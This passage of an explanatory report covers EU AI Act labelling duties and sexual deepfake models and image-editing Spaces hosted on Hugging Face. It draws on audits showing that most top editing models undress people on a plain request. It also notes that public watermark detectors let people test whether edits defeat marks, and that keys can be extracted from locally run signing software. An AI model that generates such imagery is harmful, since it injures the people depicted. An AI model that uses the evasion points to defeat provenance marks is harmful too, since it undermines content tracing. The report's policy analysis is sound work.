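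Much of what Hugging Face does falls outside these duties. The law firm Reed Smith notes that Article 50 covers complete open-source systems but not components such as models. Someone who uploads only a model's parameters to the Hub therefore doesn't have to mark anything, but a company that builds an image app on that model and offers it under its own name does. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), hosting services that only pass on other people's AI-generated content aren't deployers, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. Hugging Face could still be a provider when it offers a generator to the public under its own name, as it did with the voice-cloning demo.

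The code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. They include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both release open models. Signatories have to mark most images, audio and video with both a signed record and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt.

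Signatories also have to provide a free detector, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Hugging Face warned that this kind of access could help people evade a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues respond by requiring security measures where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, but that won't remove the conflict, because making it easier to check suspicious images also makes it easier to test whether an edit has defeated the watermark.

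The code has looser requirements for open models. Its first draft suggested encoding marks in their parameters during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage model developers to add watermarks. Providers of open-source systems don't have to prohibit users from removing signed records and can instead advise against it in the documentation. The rule that signing keys must stay secret also has an exception for software that runs on the user's own computer. Anyone who extracted such a key could sign false records, so a signature from that software is weaker evidence than one from a company's server.

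Companies also have to comply before the technical details are settled. 凤凰网 reported on 2 December that common standards for marking and detection were still in development, and Reed Smith gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making watermark detection work across providers.

Article 50 also leaves out many people who make deepfakes. The European Commission does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers, so they generally have no duty to label the deepfakes they make. A separate EU ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026.

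## Sexual deepfakes made with models hosted on Hugging Face

Someone can make a sexual deepfake through the Hub by downloading a model that another user has trained on pictures of a particular person, or by uploading a single photo to a Space that edits images. Researchers and journalists investigated the models in 2025, and a European nonprofit audited the Spaces in 2026.

### Models of particular people

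Most of these models are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that add a new subject or style to an existing image generator. Training one takes little computing power because it leaves the generator's own parameters unchanged and adjusts only a small set of extra ones. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training can take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. The LoRA itself may contain nothing sexual, but Transformer found that many of those on the Hub were meant for use with separate generators built to make pornography.

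Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing models. Nearly all were on Civitai, where the researchers counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded those models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

Hugging Face had no equivalent tag, so the researchers compared the two sites with a narrower search. They collected image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and left out rarely used ones. They then used the models' names and descriptions to judge which were meant to depict real people. They also counted models with openly sexual names, whether or not these depicted anyone real.

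| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models checked | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of real people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Models with openly sexual names | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |

The comparison is rough, because the Civitai sample included only LoRAs and used a different download cut-off. But it shows Hugging Face had a much smaller share of the deepfake models at the end of 2024. The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from the roughly 2,080 models in the second row of the table. The researchers didn't check the targets' gender for all 35,000 models.

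People were downloading the 197 models on Hugging Face about 78,000 times a month. There were probably more deepfake models on the site, since the search missed any model without one of the three terms in its name.

Names became even less informative in 2025. In May, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and some shared software for copying them to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that it had found over 5,000 of the banned models on the Hub.

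The uploaders had given the models generic names such as "Test model", so searching the Hub for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. 404 Media used a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. It looked the models up in the archivists' index on another website, which linked to the copies on Hugging Face. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. The vast majority depicted female celebrities and came from a site that people had used mainly for pornography.

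Transformer investigated the same archive about a week later and found one model for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. It sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. It also didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer soon found more deepfake models from the same accounts. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said the team was always working to identify content that broke its rules and asked people to report any they knew of.

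Relying on visitors to report models doesn't work well when uploaders have disguised them, because most visitors can't tell what they are looking at. Wagner and Cetinic's list also included each file's hash, which stays the same when someone copies the file exactly. Hugging Face could compare the hashes of its own files with such a list to find exact copies, even if they had been renamed. An uploader could avoid a match by altering the file slightly, but the check would still catch people who copy models in bulk without changing them.

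### The 2026 audit of Spaces

An image-editing Space needs only one photo and no training, so it puts many more people at risk than a collection of celebrity LoRAs does. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of these Spaces that describes three tests.

The first was a review of code. On 25 June, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, check the code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. This covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from US Senator Maggie Hassan on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% checked their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. Most of those that checked output used Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which returns an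 error instead of an explicit picture.

GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. The review could also miss safeguards outside the code, because the model a Space uses may refuse sexual requests on its own.

To address this problem, the researchers used the second test to examine nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person, and didn't try to get around refusals. Seven of the nine models complied. The test was small, but a visitor following Hugging Face's own ranking would have been most likely to use these models.

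For the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces and recorded users' requests for a week. The Spaces generated nothing and returned an error message to every user. The researchers didn't advertise them or present them as sexual. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, had Google's Gemma 4 model classify them, and checked some of the classifications by hand.

Gemma classified 73% of the requests, about 790, as sexual. In 83% of those, or about 655 requests, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. These made up three-fifths of all requests. Women were 95% of the people targeted. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so few of the targets were celebrities.

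These percentages are shares of requests, and the number of people who made them is unknown because the researchers recorded no accounts or IP addresses, to protect users' privacy. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, so a few users could account for many of the requests. Removing duplicates may also have raised the sexual share. If the researchers compared only the wording, a hundred identical requests to remove a background would have counted once, while sexual requests, which were longer and more varied, would each have counted separately.

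The share in other such Spaces could be higher or lower than 73%. Bouchaud and Semenzin call that figure a lower bound because they hadn't marketed their Space as sexual, but that doesn't follow. Mainstream services such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse these requests, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. People they turn away may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar Space, whereas someone with an ordinary photo to edit has plenty of other options.

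The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even if only a tenth of the 655 requests involved real people who hadn't agreed, that would be about 65 attempts in a week on unadvertised Spaces. The audit is therefore good evidence that people regularly try to use Spaces for this kind of abuse, but weak evidence of how common it is across the Hub.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face. Hugging Face could remove these posts more easily than the tools, because the text makes their purpose clear.

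### Who is responsible

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content involving minors and NCII. The policy is less clear about LoRAs that only reproduce someone's appearance. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, and concluded that all the models of real people they found probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models. The two sources quoted the rule on sexual content in different words, so they may have read different versions of the policy.

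In response to the audit, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem, according to a WIRED report cited in Hassan's letter. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

Sexual deepfakes are difficult to filter on the Hub. It has about 1.5 million Spaces, which can each use different code to handle prompts and pictures. Software also can't tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented. A filter that blocked all nudity would also block consensual adult content and pictures of invented people.

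Hugging Face could make a difference without filtering the whole platform. It could start by requiring developers of popular image editors to add a check such as Stable Diffusion's. In an August update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page, the nonprofit AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to produce non-consensual intimate imagery. Such a system would also flag general editors with many legitimate uses, so Hugging Face would still have to decide how to handle them. Requiring a filter seems better than removing them.

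Hugging Face also has more control over Spaces than over downloads, because Spaces run on its own service and it can shut them down. Hassan quotes a lead researcher at AI Forensics, who argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" the tools doesn't excuse the company from responsibility for predictable results. This view assigns the company more responsibility than its executives did in Teen Vogue, where they placed responsibility on "society as a whole".

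Hassan, the committee's ranking member, sent her letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026. She asked how many offending tools the company had found and removed, how victims could report them, and what specific technical limits had prevented it from filtering. The last question matters most for judging the company's defence. She asked for a reply by 20 August, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face sent one.

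*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content. The referral doesn't establish that Hugging Face broke the law.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The new provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

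The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to providers that offer a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also applies the ban when a system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent that. A general image editor that undresses people on a plain request could meet the second condition, even if its developer built it for ordinary editing. Safeguards could include training a model to refuse, filtering its prompts and checking its output.

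The person who builds a Space and offers it to the public is the most obvious provider. It is less certain whether Hugging Face is a provider too. The regulation mentions providers that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface, but doesn't say that a site hosting someone else's system becomes its provider.

Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't cover banned systems. But Alexandersson adds that it isn't clear whether the ban covers people who distribute only a model's parameters. Stan argued that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. This argument is more convincing for downloadable models than for Spaces, which are working systems that anyone can use in a browser.

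The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and may settle some of this. As a host, Hugging Face also has duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which Hawkins and colleagues say requires procedures for reporting and removing illegal content. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used that law to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps. The Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, doesn't mention Hugging Face.

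It is also uncertain whether the ban covers private individuals. Alexandersson says it does, but the regulation's explanation refers to "deployers", as Article 50 does, and private users generally don't count as deployers. Someone who makes and shares such an image may still break national criminal law.

Nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy when the EU's ban began on 2 December, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stricter rules for Spaces wouldn't affect sites like these, which can run open models on other companies' computers.

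### What labels can't prevent

A label can help the victim of a sexual deepfake in some cases. If an employer or a school believes the picture is real, a watermark could show that AI made it. A blackmailer who threatens to pass off a fake as real loses some leverage if the victim can prove that it is AI-generated. A hidden watermark could also help a website recognise the output of a particular generator and remove it.

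But as with the Swift images, the harm doesn't depend on deceiving viewers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* quotes the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, herself a target of such images, who wrote that their deeper purpose is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". A labelled picture can still do this, and people can still send it to the victim's family or colleagues. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing such content afterwards or being transparent about it was "not nearly enough". An undressing site could mark every picture it made, as Article 50 requires, and still break the new ban.

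Filters act earlier, because they can stop the picture from reaching the user. Checking the output is harder to evade than checking the prompt, since rewording a request doesn't change what the finished picture shows. A Space could also compare the result with the uploaded photo and block edits that expose more of the person's body. This would allow most ordinary edits but block some that the person had agreed to. Someone who copies the code can delete a filter, just as they can delete a watermarking step. The filter would still stop people who rely on a ready-made Space because they can't or won't run a model themselves.

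Removing models and Spaces makes them harder to find but doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. After Civitai's ban, for example, its users moved thousands of models to Hugging Face within months. But they had to disguise the models and build a separate index, which probably put off some casual users. Banning prolific uploaders could also help. Hawkins and colleagues found that one Civitai account had uploaded 975 of the models tagged "Celebrity".

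Consent checks address the harm most directly but are hard to do well for photos. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. This is practical for models because each is uploaded once and a moderator can review it. Undressing sites mostly ask users to tick a box saying they have permission. Mantzarlis tested ten of them with an AI-generated picture of a person who couldn't have consented, and none rejected it because of its content.

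Hugging Face's voice consent gate works better than a tick box because the speaker has to record a new sentence. A photo doesn't offer the same protection because anyone can save one from the internet. An image editor could ask for a live picture of the user's face and compare it with the uploaded photo, but it would then have to collect biometric data from everyone who wanted to edit a portrait. It would make more sense to require the check only for sexual edits and block them if the user doesn't complete it.
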